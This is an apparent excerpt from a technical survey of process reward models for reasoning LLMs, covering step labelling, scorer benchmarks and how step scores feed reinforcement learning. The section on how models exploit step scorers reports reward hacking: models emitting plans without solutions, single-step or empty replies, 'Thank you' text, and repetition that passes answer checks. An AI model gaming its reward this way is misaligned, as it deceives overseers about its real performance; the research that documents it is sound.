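$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

The fall of 0.625 is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. A fall from 6/8 to 4/8 would be only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the first estimate to 0.05 would take 75 continuations per step.

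Adding continuations can make hard labels less accurate. If a model recovers from a bad step 5% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with eight continuations and a 96% chance with 64. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared automatic labels with their own on 160 steps from grade-school problems. Hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four continuations and less often as they added more, while soft labels kept improving. Stronger completing models also produced better labels.

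Zhang and colleagues tried requiring from 1/8 to 7/8 of the continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct, and the scorers got worse as the threshold rose. This is probably because, on a hard problem, only one in eight continuations from a valid step may succeed. Both kinds of label also ignore the success rate before the step, although the drop in that rate from one step to the next revealed the error in the example.

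Soft labels keep more information than hard ones, and *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues that uncertain labels, those near 0.5, naturally have less influence on training. This is true only while the scorer's prediction is also near 0.5. The gradient at the scorer's raw output equals its score minus the label, so a score of 0.9 on a step labelled 0.5 produces a gradient of 0.4, four times the size it would be if the label were 1.

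Sampling also takes a lot of compute. At eight completions per step, a chain of 20 steps needs 160. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, reduces this by using binary search to find the first wrong step. It tests whether the model can still reach the right answer from the middle of a wrong chain. If it can, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. For 20 steps, this takes about five tests, or 40 completions. The search assumes that a chain stays wrong after its first error, so it can pick the wrong step if the model repairs an error.

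### Comparing the labels

A third source of labels is a judge, a general language model prompted to assess each step. Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on all three kinds of label and tested them in both ways:

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
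| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the new data, scorers trained on continuation labels were the best at choosing answers but nearly the worst at locating errors. Human labels produced the opposite pattern, with less than a third as many solutions. None of the scorers beat majority voting, which reached 66.2% in the best-of-8 test.

The two tests disagree because best-of-8 counts a correct answer as a success even when the reasoning is faulty. In ProcessBench, the reasoning is faulty in 3.5% of the solutions that reach correct answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those in the hardest set. A scorer that rightly rejects such solutions can lose accuracy in best-of-8. Wang and colleagues used best-of-N when they found that their continuation labels beat PRM800K on competition problems, so their result may not contradict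 the table. They also noted that PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the smaller models they tested.

Some scorers seem to have become answer checkers. Four public scorers gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Results also depend on how the step scores are combined. Suppose a scorer that predicts future success gives 0.85, 0.95 and 1.0 to the three steps of a correct pens chain. Multiplying these scores gives 0.81, which penalises the chain for early uncertainty that later steps resolved. Zhang and colleagues got better results from such scorers by using only the last score.

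They combined the two sources of labels by keeping a solution only when the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. The two sources make different mistakes, so their agreement is more reliable than either alone. This filter removed about 60% of the data, but a scorer trained on the rest located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With more data, the method produced a 7-billion-parameter scorer with an F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge when prompted directly. After filtering, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones.

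### Step scores from answers alone

Continuations and judges both need extra work for every step. Implicit process rewards, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, need only an answer check for each finished chain. In 2025, Cui and colleagues used them in PRIME, a method for training reasoning models.

The method uses two copies of a language model. One, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, and the trainer adjusts the other, $\pi_\phi$. The reward for a response $y$ to a question $x$ is

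$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The trainer adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that $r$ is high for correct responses and low for wrong ones. The logarithm makes the reward a sum over tokens, so each step gets its own share. For a step that runs from token $a$ to token $b$, the share is

$$r_{\text{step}} = \beta \sum_{t=a}^{b} \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

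Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the fixed model gives the correct subtraction a probability of 0.70 and the faulty one 0.10. If the trained copy gives them 0.90 and 0.02, the reward for the correct subtraction is ln(0.90/0.70), or about +0.25, and the reward for the faulty one is ln(0.02/0.10), or about −1.61.

These rewards measure future success, not validity. Adding them up to any point in the chain gives

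$$\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[ e^{r(y)/\beta} \right]$$

where the average covers all the ways in which the fixed model might finish the response. The sum therefore acts as an estimate of how well things will go from that point, and each step's reward is the change in this estimate, as in potential-based shaping.

The weakness is that the training loss depends only on each chain's total. If the copy put the −1.61 on the division instead of the subtraction, the loss for that chain would be the same. Only comparisons with other chains can move the negative score to the right step, and that takes a lot of data. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter scorer of this kind had an F1 of 26.7 after training on 3,200 labelled chains and 41.5 after 197,000. Such scorers are still poor at locating errors,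 though they may be useful as training rewards.

The results also depend on who runs the test. The second version of the PRIME project's public scorer gets 46.6 in Fan and colleagues' table and 31.3 in Zhang and colleagues'. One possible reason is that a log ratio has no natural cut-off between good and bad, so each tester must choose one.

### Scorers that write out their checks

The scorers described so far read a chain in a single pass, with the depth limit described earlier. A generative process reward model first writes a check of the step, such as "48 minus 9 is 39, not 41", and then gives its verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes a common way to turn the verdict into a score. If the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" are $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$, then

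$$r = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

Raw scores of 2 and 0 give a step score of 0.88. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that a written check has the further benefit of identifying the error.

Most generative scorers learn from worked checks written by a larger model, which developers filter using human labels or continuations. Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), by Fan and colleagues, uses neither. Its scorer reads a question and a chain, writes out its reasoning, labels every step, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. During training with GRPO, the scorer receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if not. The step labels don't affect the reward. But on a pens chain that ends in 14, a scorer that flags the error in 48 − 9 = 41 is more likely to predict that the answer is wrong, so training reinforces checking steps.

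They support this with a bound from information theory. Let $Z$ be the written thoughts, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the answer is correct, $R$ what the model has computed before it starts to write, and $P_e$ the rate of wrong predictions. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information the thoughts contain about the step labels. The terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the answer, the uncertainty from wrong predictions, and the uncertainty that would remain if the step labels were known. If these are 0.9, 0.29 (for a 5% error rate) and 0.1 bits, the thoughts must contain at least 0.51 bits about the step labels.

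A scorer could satisfy the bound by detecting that there is a mistake somewhere, without locating it. The bound's right side can never exceed 1 bit, because the answer is either correct or not, while locating one error among eight equally likely steps takes 3 bits.

The experiments are better evidence. A 4-billion-parameter model that thinks at length before answering went from an F1 of 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 chains labelled only by their answers. A related model without long thinking went from 63.8 to 77.7, but training added only 0.7 points when this model gave its labels without written thoughts. Writing the thoughts increased its average output from 48 tokens per chain to about 1,830.

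TIPS can also fail in the way the bound allows. An older 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at predicting whether answers were correct, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Chains whose mistakes cancel out are another risk. If a scorer finds both errors in 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 9 = 39 and concludes that the final answer is wrong, it gets no reward, because the final answer, 13, is correct.

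### Steps that a program can verify

In formal mathematics, labels can be exact. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short proof in which every line states its justification, either an assumption or a rule applied to earlier lines. A program can check such a proof line by line and label each step as valid or invalid, with no sampling noise.

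Most chains of thought are in ordinary language, so someone must translate them before a checker can test the steps. The checker would reject 48 − 9 = 41 as incorrect arithmetic, but it would accept 48 + 9 = 57, even though Mia gave the 9 pens away and the step should subtract them. It can catch that error only if the translation also states what the question asks.

Researchers therefore also use formal checkers to produce training data. For FOVER, Kamoi and colleagues labelled formal reasoning with Isabelle and Z3, an automatic logic solver, and tested whether the resulting scorer also worked on ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels grounded in Lean to train a scorer that reads only natural-language proofs. This scorer can judge proofs that nobody has formalised, but its judgements are predictions and can be wrong.

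*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives up generality to keep the exact check. It attaches a small test to each operation, derived from the input and output types the operation allows. The paper argues that a model can learn to fool learned scorers, a weakness that answer checks had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) gives a similar warning about training directly on the scores. But type tests can miss errors. A rule that every result must be a whole number of pens would reject 37 ÷ 3 but accept the incorrect 48 − 9 = 41.

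### Results on ProcessBench

The table gives F1 scores from Fan and colleagues' comparison, with the scale of each model in parameters:

| Scorer | Source of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data, 7 billion | Continuations | 28.9 |
| Implicit rewards, 4 billion | Answers | 41.5 |
| PRM800K, 7 billion | People | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM, 14 billion, writes checks | People and a larger model | 59.1 |
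| SCAN, 4 billion | Continuations, with noise correction | 61.7 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion, writes checks | Continuations and a larger model | 77.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72 billion | Continuations and a judge | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4 billion, writes checks | Answers | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the starting models differ. The 4-billion-parameter models behind TIPS scored above 60 with no training as scorers, higher than the older 7-billion-parameter model scored with human labels. The fairest comparison is between scorers that share a starting model, where TIPS without long thinking scored 77.7, SCAN 61.7 and implicit rewards 41.5. Two prompted general models scored above 79, so a separately trained scorer may be worth building mainly when it is much smaller and cheaper to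 run.

The averages also hide weak results on chains that reach the right answer through a mistake, where a step scorer adds most because an answer check already catches wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter scorer located the error in 58.1% of these chains, and the scorer trained on PRM800K did so in 38.2%.

### New subjects and long chains

Scorers get worse on problems unlike those they trained on. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data has an F1 of 62.5 on grade-school problems and 7.7 on the hardest olympiad set. The scorer trained on human labels from PRM800K transfers better, falling from 68.2 to 44.3, although PRM800K covers only competition problems of moderate difficulty. Lightman and colleagues also tried their large scorer on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. It picked correct answers to 72.9% of the questions, against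 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority voting. These exams are only a modest change of subject, since they all require careful calculation.

What counts as a valid step differs in other fields. When a model answers questions from retrieved documents, *PRO-Step* checks both whether the reasoning is sound and whether the documents support it. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a scorer for biology laboratory protocols. The scorer judges each step, names the type of error, and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. When agents use tools, a task can fail because of an action the model never took, so no written step is clearly wrong. TIPS raised the accuracy of locating the first error in such tasks by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average.

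Long chains in which a model corrects itself are a bigger problem. The solutions in ProcessBench average between 5 and 9 steps, and at most 9.1% of the solutions in any group have 15 or more. The 8,450-token response mentioned earlier has about 400 sentences. If a scorer wrongly rejects 1% of valid sentences, and these errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 98% of flawless chains of that length.

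Marking the first error also stops making sense when a chain corrects itself. In the chain that begins 4 × 12 = 46, the first step is wrong but does no harm to the answer, and a label that stops there leaves the sound steps that follow unlabelled. Success estimates fit these chains better because they rise again after the correction, but they take a great deal of computation at this length. If the average continuation covers half the response, eight continuations from each of 400 sentences come to about 13.5 million tokens to label one chain.

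## Training a model on step scores

A process reward model gives one score per step, but reinforcement learning uses an advantage for every token. Whoever trains the model has to choose how to combine the scores into advantages, and a poor choice can ruin training even when the scores are sensible.

### Sums, minimums and progress

Suppose a scorer gives 0.6 to each of the twenty steps in one chain and 0.95 to each of the four steps in another. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so the first chain gets 12 and the second 3.8. Training then favours the longer chain, although every one of its steps is more doubtful. Other rules give different totals:

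| Rule | Twenty steps at 0.6 | Four steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 3.8 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Sum of logarithms | −10.2 | −0.21 |
| Progress from a starting value of 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| Sum, only if the answer is correct | 12 or 0 | 3.8 or 0 |

Taking the minimum step score reverses the order, because each chain then gets the score of its worst step. It also lowers a chain's score for a mistake that the model later corrects.

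The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each step by the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. Adding these logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which favours short chains. An empty response scores 0, the highest possible total.

Progress is the change a step makes to the estimated probability of success, as in potential-based shaping. In the twenty-step chain, the first step raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 and receives a reward of 0.10. The other nineteen leave it unchanged and receive nothing. The rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, so padding the chain with extra steps doesn't increase the total. This works only if the scores estimate future success rather than the validity of each step.

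Counting step scores only when the answer is correct stops a wrong chain from outscoring a correct one. It does not stop padding, since a padded correct chain would still get 12 and a shorter correct one 3.8. It also leaves the model with nothing to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong.

### Blaming the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE around the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score $r_w$ in a chain of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

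$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

If a scorer rates the multiplication, subtraction and division steps of a pens chain 0.9, −0.7 and 0.6, the low score is for the mistake 48 − 9 = 41. Adding each step's score to those that follow gives credits of +0.8, −0.1 and +0.6, so the faulty subtraction gets only a slight penalty and the division that produces the wrong answer gets a reward. PURE gives credits of −0.7, −0.7 and 0. The correct multiplication is penalised for the subtraction error, as it would be with an outcome reward, so PURE gives up some precision in exchange for stability.

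The trainer can get nearly the same result without changing the rest of the code, by rescaling each score before adding:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

With $T$ at 0.1, the value used in training, almost all the weight in the pens chain falls on the subtraction.

A response from training shows why summing step scores is dangerous. The first three of its nine steps only planned the solution, and several later steps were wrong. Summing gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and the first wrong step −1.07, so the model would learn to plan without ever solving the problem. The minimum form, calculated here with $T$ at 1, made all nine advantages negative, with the largest penalty, −0.32, on the first wrong step.

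Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on the human labels in PRM800K. They used it to train three models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight responses per problem. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | General model, 7B | Mathematics model, 7B | Mathematics model, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
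| Answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

These runs used the minimum form of the step scores. With summed scores, training of the larger mathematics model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average was around 30%, well below where it started. Runs with minimum-form scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the answers-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

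On that model, a jump from 60.0% to 82.5% on AMC 2023, one of the five benchmarks, accounts for 4.5 points of the mixed reward's 5-point lead over answers alone. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so the leads on the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are probably a better guide. All these figures come from the best checkpoints saved during training, so they don't show how the models scored at the end.

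### How models exploit a step scorer

Every run that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone eventually ended in reward hacking, though the minimum form delayed it. In the minimum-form run on the larger mathematics model, the share of correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the step reward kept rising.

Models hacked the scores in different ways depending on how the trainer combined them. When the trainer summed the scores, models wrote plans without solutions. When it used a baseline that subtracted the average step reward at every step, chains with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to write its whole response as one step. In other runs, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it scores such a phrase as a harmless opening even though no solution follows.

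*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the same failures with different scorers. A model trained against a scorer built from labels came to give irrelevant or empty responses. With a scorer built without labels, the model began hacking much later, by writing a single reasoning step and stopping. In a further run, these trivial responses disappeared, but the model still gamed the scorer by putting its full solution into one long step.

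Checking answers for a tenth of the problems kept PURE's main run stable, but answer checks can also reward bad responses. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began to produce some long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check. The first appeared at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Counting such responses as wrong did not help much, because the model produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

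Agents that use tools can similarly overdo useful steps. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) rewarded a video-editing model for steps such as inspecting footage and reflecting on its work. After update 30, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell, because the model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Fading out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 fixed this, but the average score on the first three types of task was then 0.568, barely above the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

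*Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that current scorers often rely on shallow signs of consistency. Such scorers are easier to exploit than one that tracked valid reasoning perfectly would be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained on plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Rewarding what reasoning text says can also make the text a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

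### Progress measured with another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure progress, and that a different model should supply the measurement. They call the model in training the base and the other model the prover. The reward for taking step $a$ from the partial chain $s$ is

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s, a)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the base model's chance of success after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that change.

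Rewarding the base model's own progress would add nothing new, because the policy gradient from an outcome reward already pushes each step, on average, in proportion to its effect on the base model's success. Adding the same quantity again multiplies the update by $1 + \alpha$ without changing its direction. With enough samples to average out the noise, outcome data therefore carry as much information as exact progress scores for the same model.

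A very strong prover doesn't help either. If the base model restates the pens question, a strong prover succeeds both before and after the restatement, so the progress is 0. It would also succeed after most wrong turns, so its progress scores hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones. Using the prover's success rate itself as the reward is worse, because the restatement then gets nearly the full score. Setlur and colleagues saw models trained this way learn to rephrase the question and never solve it. A very weak prover is just as uninformative, because it fails whatever step it starts from.

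One way to get a prover of middling strength is to give the base model several attempts. If it succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Suppose a good step on a hard problem gives the base model a 10% chance of success and a bad step gives it a 2% chance. A prover that makes four attempts with the base model has a 34% chance of succeeding after the good step and an 8% chance after the bad one, so the gap grows from 8 to 27 points. On an easier problem where the base model's chances are 60% and 30%, a prover with 32 attempts almost always succeeds after either step, and the gap almost disappears.

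They also prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the base model. The bound rises when the prover's progress varies more between the base model's possible steps, and falls when the steps that help the prover differ from those that help the base model. A prover weaker than the base model can therefore be useful. The proof assumes exact values for every step, which a trained scorer can only approximate.

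In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained scorers to predict the prover's progress and used them to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Both models were over 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, whereas earlier work with automatically labelled step scores had gained only 1–2%. They also reached the outcome-reward accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations, though this doesn't count the continuations needed to train the scorer. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though the models in training soon overtook it.

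The method also preserved variety. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on progress rewards was more likely to reach a correct answer at least once than the one trained on outcome rewards. From 64 attempts on, the outcome-trained model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. A progress reward can reinforce a useful first step even when the chain fails, which could partly offset the loss of rare correct methods that Bu and colleagues proved for outcome rewards.

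### Estimating values from continuations

If a model's own progress gives the same average update as an outcome reward, its only possible benefit is less noise. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that this benefit can be large. Their method keeps PPO but drops its value network. At the end of every step, it estimates the chance of success $\hat{V}$ from nine continuations by the current model, in the same way as Math-Shepherd's soft labels. Every token in step $t$ then gets the advantage

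$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_t) - \hat{V}(s_{t-1})$$

where $s_t$ is the chain up to the end of step $t$. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on their text.

In the earlier pens example, the correct multiplication had a true advantage of +0.15. With nine continuations at each point, the standard error is about 0.19, so a single estimate could easily have the wrong sign. But the estimates are unbiased, so their errors cancel out over many chains. A fixed scorer repeats the same errors, so they do not cancel, and the model can learn to exploit them. The continuations also come from the current model, so there is no separate scorer to retrain.

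The value network that VinePPO replaces estimated values poorly. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked both methods against a near-exact reference computed from 256 continuations per point. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the network's predictions came within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO's estimates. At picking the best of five sampled next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training, although it appeared well trained by a common overall measure of fit. Its errors also grew towards the end of a chain, perhaps because it had memorised typical openings, while VinePPO's errors shrank as the ending became more certain.

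In tests on models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on both grade-school and competition mathematics. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the steps and a third of the time, and the larger one did so in about a third of the steps and two thirds of the time. Using nine continuations was also faster overall than using one or three.

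Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success, which suggests that a trainer could save work by sampling only at the few that matter.

### Step-GRPO

Some methods avoid credit assignment within the chain and use step scores only to grade the chain as a whole. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, combine the scores into one number and add it to GRPO's usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format. They give the step $i$ with score $p_i$ a value $u_i = p_i + 1/\sqrt{i}$, which favours early steps, and compute

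$$r = \frac{1}{n \ln(n+e)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{u_i u_j / T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{u_i u_k / T}}\, p_j$$

They call this step attention because the fraction has the same form as an attention weight, but the fraction depends only on the steps' scores and positions, not on the model's attention.

In the opening example, the formula gives 0.19 to the twenty steps at 0.6 and 0.50 to the four steps at 0.95, so it doesn't reward length for its own sake. It can still encourage the one-step responses seen in PURE, since a single step at 0.95 gets 0.72.

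The step reward also puts most weight on early steps with high scores, which are the least likely to contain the mistake. Suppose a chain about pens has step scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, where the 0.1 marks a faulty subtraction. At the temperature used in training, $T = 0.3$, the step reward is 0.50. If the subtraction were correct and scored 0.9, the step reward would rise only to 0.51, while the plain average would rise from 0.60 to 0.87 and the minimum from 0.1 to 0.8. The answer reward would usually be lower because of this mistake.

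Li, Wang and colleagues report good results from training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 11,215 problems. They updated only a small set of added parameters, at an estimated cost of $38. The model's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of about two and a half problems, and from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500. Its average response on AIME shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779.

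They also compared their formula with the minimum, the mean and the maximum. Chains got longer under all three, and the maximum hardly improved accuracy. Under step attention, chains got shorter and more accurate. They credit this to the formula's emphasis on important steps and its resistance to reward hacking. The divisor $\ln(n+e)$, which directly penalises extra steps, could explain much of the shortening.

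### Process and outcome rewards in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds of reward directly, using GRPO on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Their step reward needs no learned scorer. A program compares each calculation with those in the reference solution, and the reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They then mixed this reward with an answer reward in different proportions:

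| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Step rewards alone beat answer rewards alone by 10 points. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the final answer, so step rewards partly check the answer too. Step rewards also need a worked solution to every problem, and would reject a valid method that the reference doesn't use.

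The researchers suggest that the score dips at a weight of 0.1 because the two signals conflict, but each result comes from a single training run, so chance could account for a difference of 4 or 5 points. The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it answered directly, so writing steps may account for some of the improvement over it.

Accuracy improved, but the chains did not. On 45 questions, the logic of the chain was sound in 22% of cases after training on steps alone, compared with 40% after training on answers alone and 56% before training. The chains also strayed further from the reference length and sometimes repeated steps. This reward can favour repetition. If the program accepts a repeated match, a chain that writes 4 × 12 = 48 three times and then the incorrect 48 − 9 = 41 gets 3/4, while a chain that writes each once gets 1/2. The mix with a weight of 0.9 on steps had sound logic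 most often, in 60% of cases, and lost less than 3 points of accuracy. These results from Palandye and colleagues offer some support for adding even a small answer reward.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and takes a lot of resources to retrain. DeepSeek found such scorers useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale training the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. The paper adds that this failure does not mean the approach can't work.

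The objection that labelling steps requires too much sampling is strongest at DeepSeek's scale. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million chains had only twenty steps, sampling nine continuations per step would produce about 950 million continuations. Li, Wang and colleagues estimate that labelling steps generally takes more than 20 times as many samples as checking final answers. It may also be better to use extra samples on more questions.

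PURE's results support the objection about hacking, at least when step scores are the only reward. Its mixed runs suggest that keeping some answer checks in the training data partly addresses the problem. VinePPO avoids two of the other objections, because it doesn't judge whether a step is valid and a badly placed cut only makes the credit coarser. But it works only where a program can check answers, so it can't extend training to the open-ended tasks where outcome rewards are weakest.

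Retraining the scorer may take fewer resources than DeepSeek feared. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes training a model to answer questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The model first quotes evidence from the document and then reasons from it. A scorer rates the quoted evidence from 1 to 5, comparing all the responses to a question at once. The total reward weights format at 0.1, evidence at 0.3 and the answer at 0.6. A wrong answer with perfect evidence can therefore get at most 0.4, while a correct answer in the right format gets at least 0.7.

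Every 20 training steps, the researchers update the scorer on recent responses where its rating agreed with the outcome, meaning high ratings with correct answers and low ratings with wrong ones. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was:

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 53.2% | 53.8% | 55.0% |
| 30B, without long thinking | 48.1% | 53.1% | 55.6% |
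| 30B, with long thinking | 58.0% | 59.2% | 63.1% |

The evidence reward added 1.2 to 3.9 points to the gains from outcome rewards. This comparison does not separate the effect of the evidence reward from that of retraining the scorer. The update rule also discards the cases that an outcome reward gets wrong, where good evidence led to a wrong answer or poor evidence led to a correct one. Guan and colleagues score only one well-defined stage of the response, which is much easier than scoring each of several hundred sentences.

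Outcome rewards may also create the problem that step scores would have to solve. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to hard science questions by guessing and then verifying the guess. It conjectures that outcome rewards teach this behaviour, since a correct guess receives the same reward as a derivation and giving up receives none. It recommends penalising the process as well, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture in a controlled training experiment.

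### What developers reported using

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly use outcome rewards to train reasoning. DeepSeek used automatic checks to train R1 on mathematics, code and logic, and Cheng and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 as another leading model trained with verifiable rewards. Li, Wang and colleagues write that commercial use of process reward models in reinforcement learning remains limited compared with methods like GRPO. Companies that keep their recipes private may train differently.

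DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests, where no program could check the answer, but it limited their influence. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, it applied preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, so that it interfered as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward covered the whole response, including the chain of thought.

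## Step signals from the model's own probabilities

A learned scorer takes data and computation to build, and a model can learn to exploit it. The model in training already computes a probability for every token it might write, and trainers have turned these probabilities into signals. They can show whether a step made the correct answer more likely, where the model was unsure what to write next, and how confident it was overall. (PRIME's log-ratio rewards use probabilities too, but they need a second model trained on checked answers.)

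| Signal | Correct answer needed? | What the trainer reads | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in answer likelihood | Yes | Probability of the correct answer after each step | One short pass per step |
| Answer likelihood as the whole reward | Yes, but no checker | Probability of the reference answer after the chain | One pass over the answer |
| Token entropy | Yes, for the reward it redistributes | Next-token distribution at every token | Almost none |
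| Confidence | No | Next-token distribution at every token | Almost none |
| Majority vote | No | Final answers of several responses | None if the trainer already samples groups |

### Steps that make the answer more likely

*SWAP* is the training method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The trainer cuts the chain after step $k$, appends the known correct answer $a^*$, and reads how likely the model finds it:

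$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|} \ln p_\theta(a^* \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the steps so far, and $|a^*|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The value before any reasoning is $\ell_0$. The credit for step $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

so a step earns credit only if it lifts the likelihood above every earlier value.

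Suppose the answer to the pens problem, 13, is a single token with a probability of 0.05 before the chain starts. A four-step chain might then go like this:

| Step | Probability of 13 afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 0.20 | ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 |
| Wonders whether Mia counts as a friend | 0.15 | 0 |
| 48 − 9 = 39 | 0.60 | ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 |
| Repeats that 3 friends share 39 pens | 0.62 | ln(0.62/0.60) = 0.03 |

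The subtraction step gets credit only for the rise above 0.20, the earlier peak, and not for recovering the probability lost in the detour. The credits add up to ln(0.62/0.05), or 2.52, so a model can't get more credit by repeatedly lowering the probability and raising it again.

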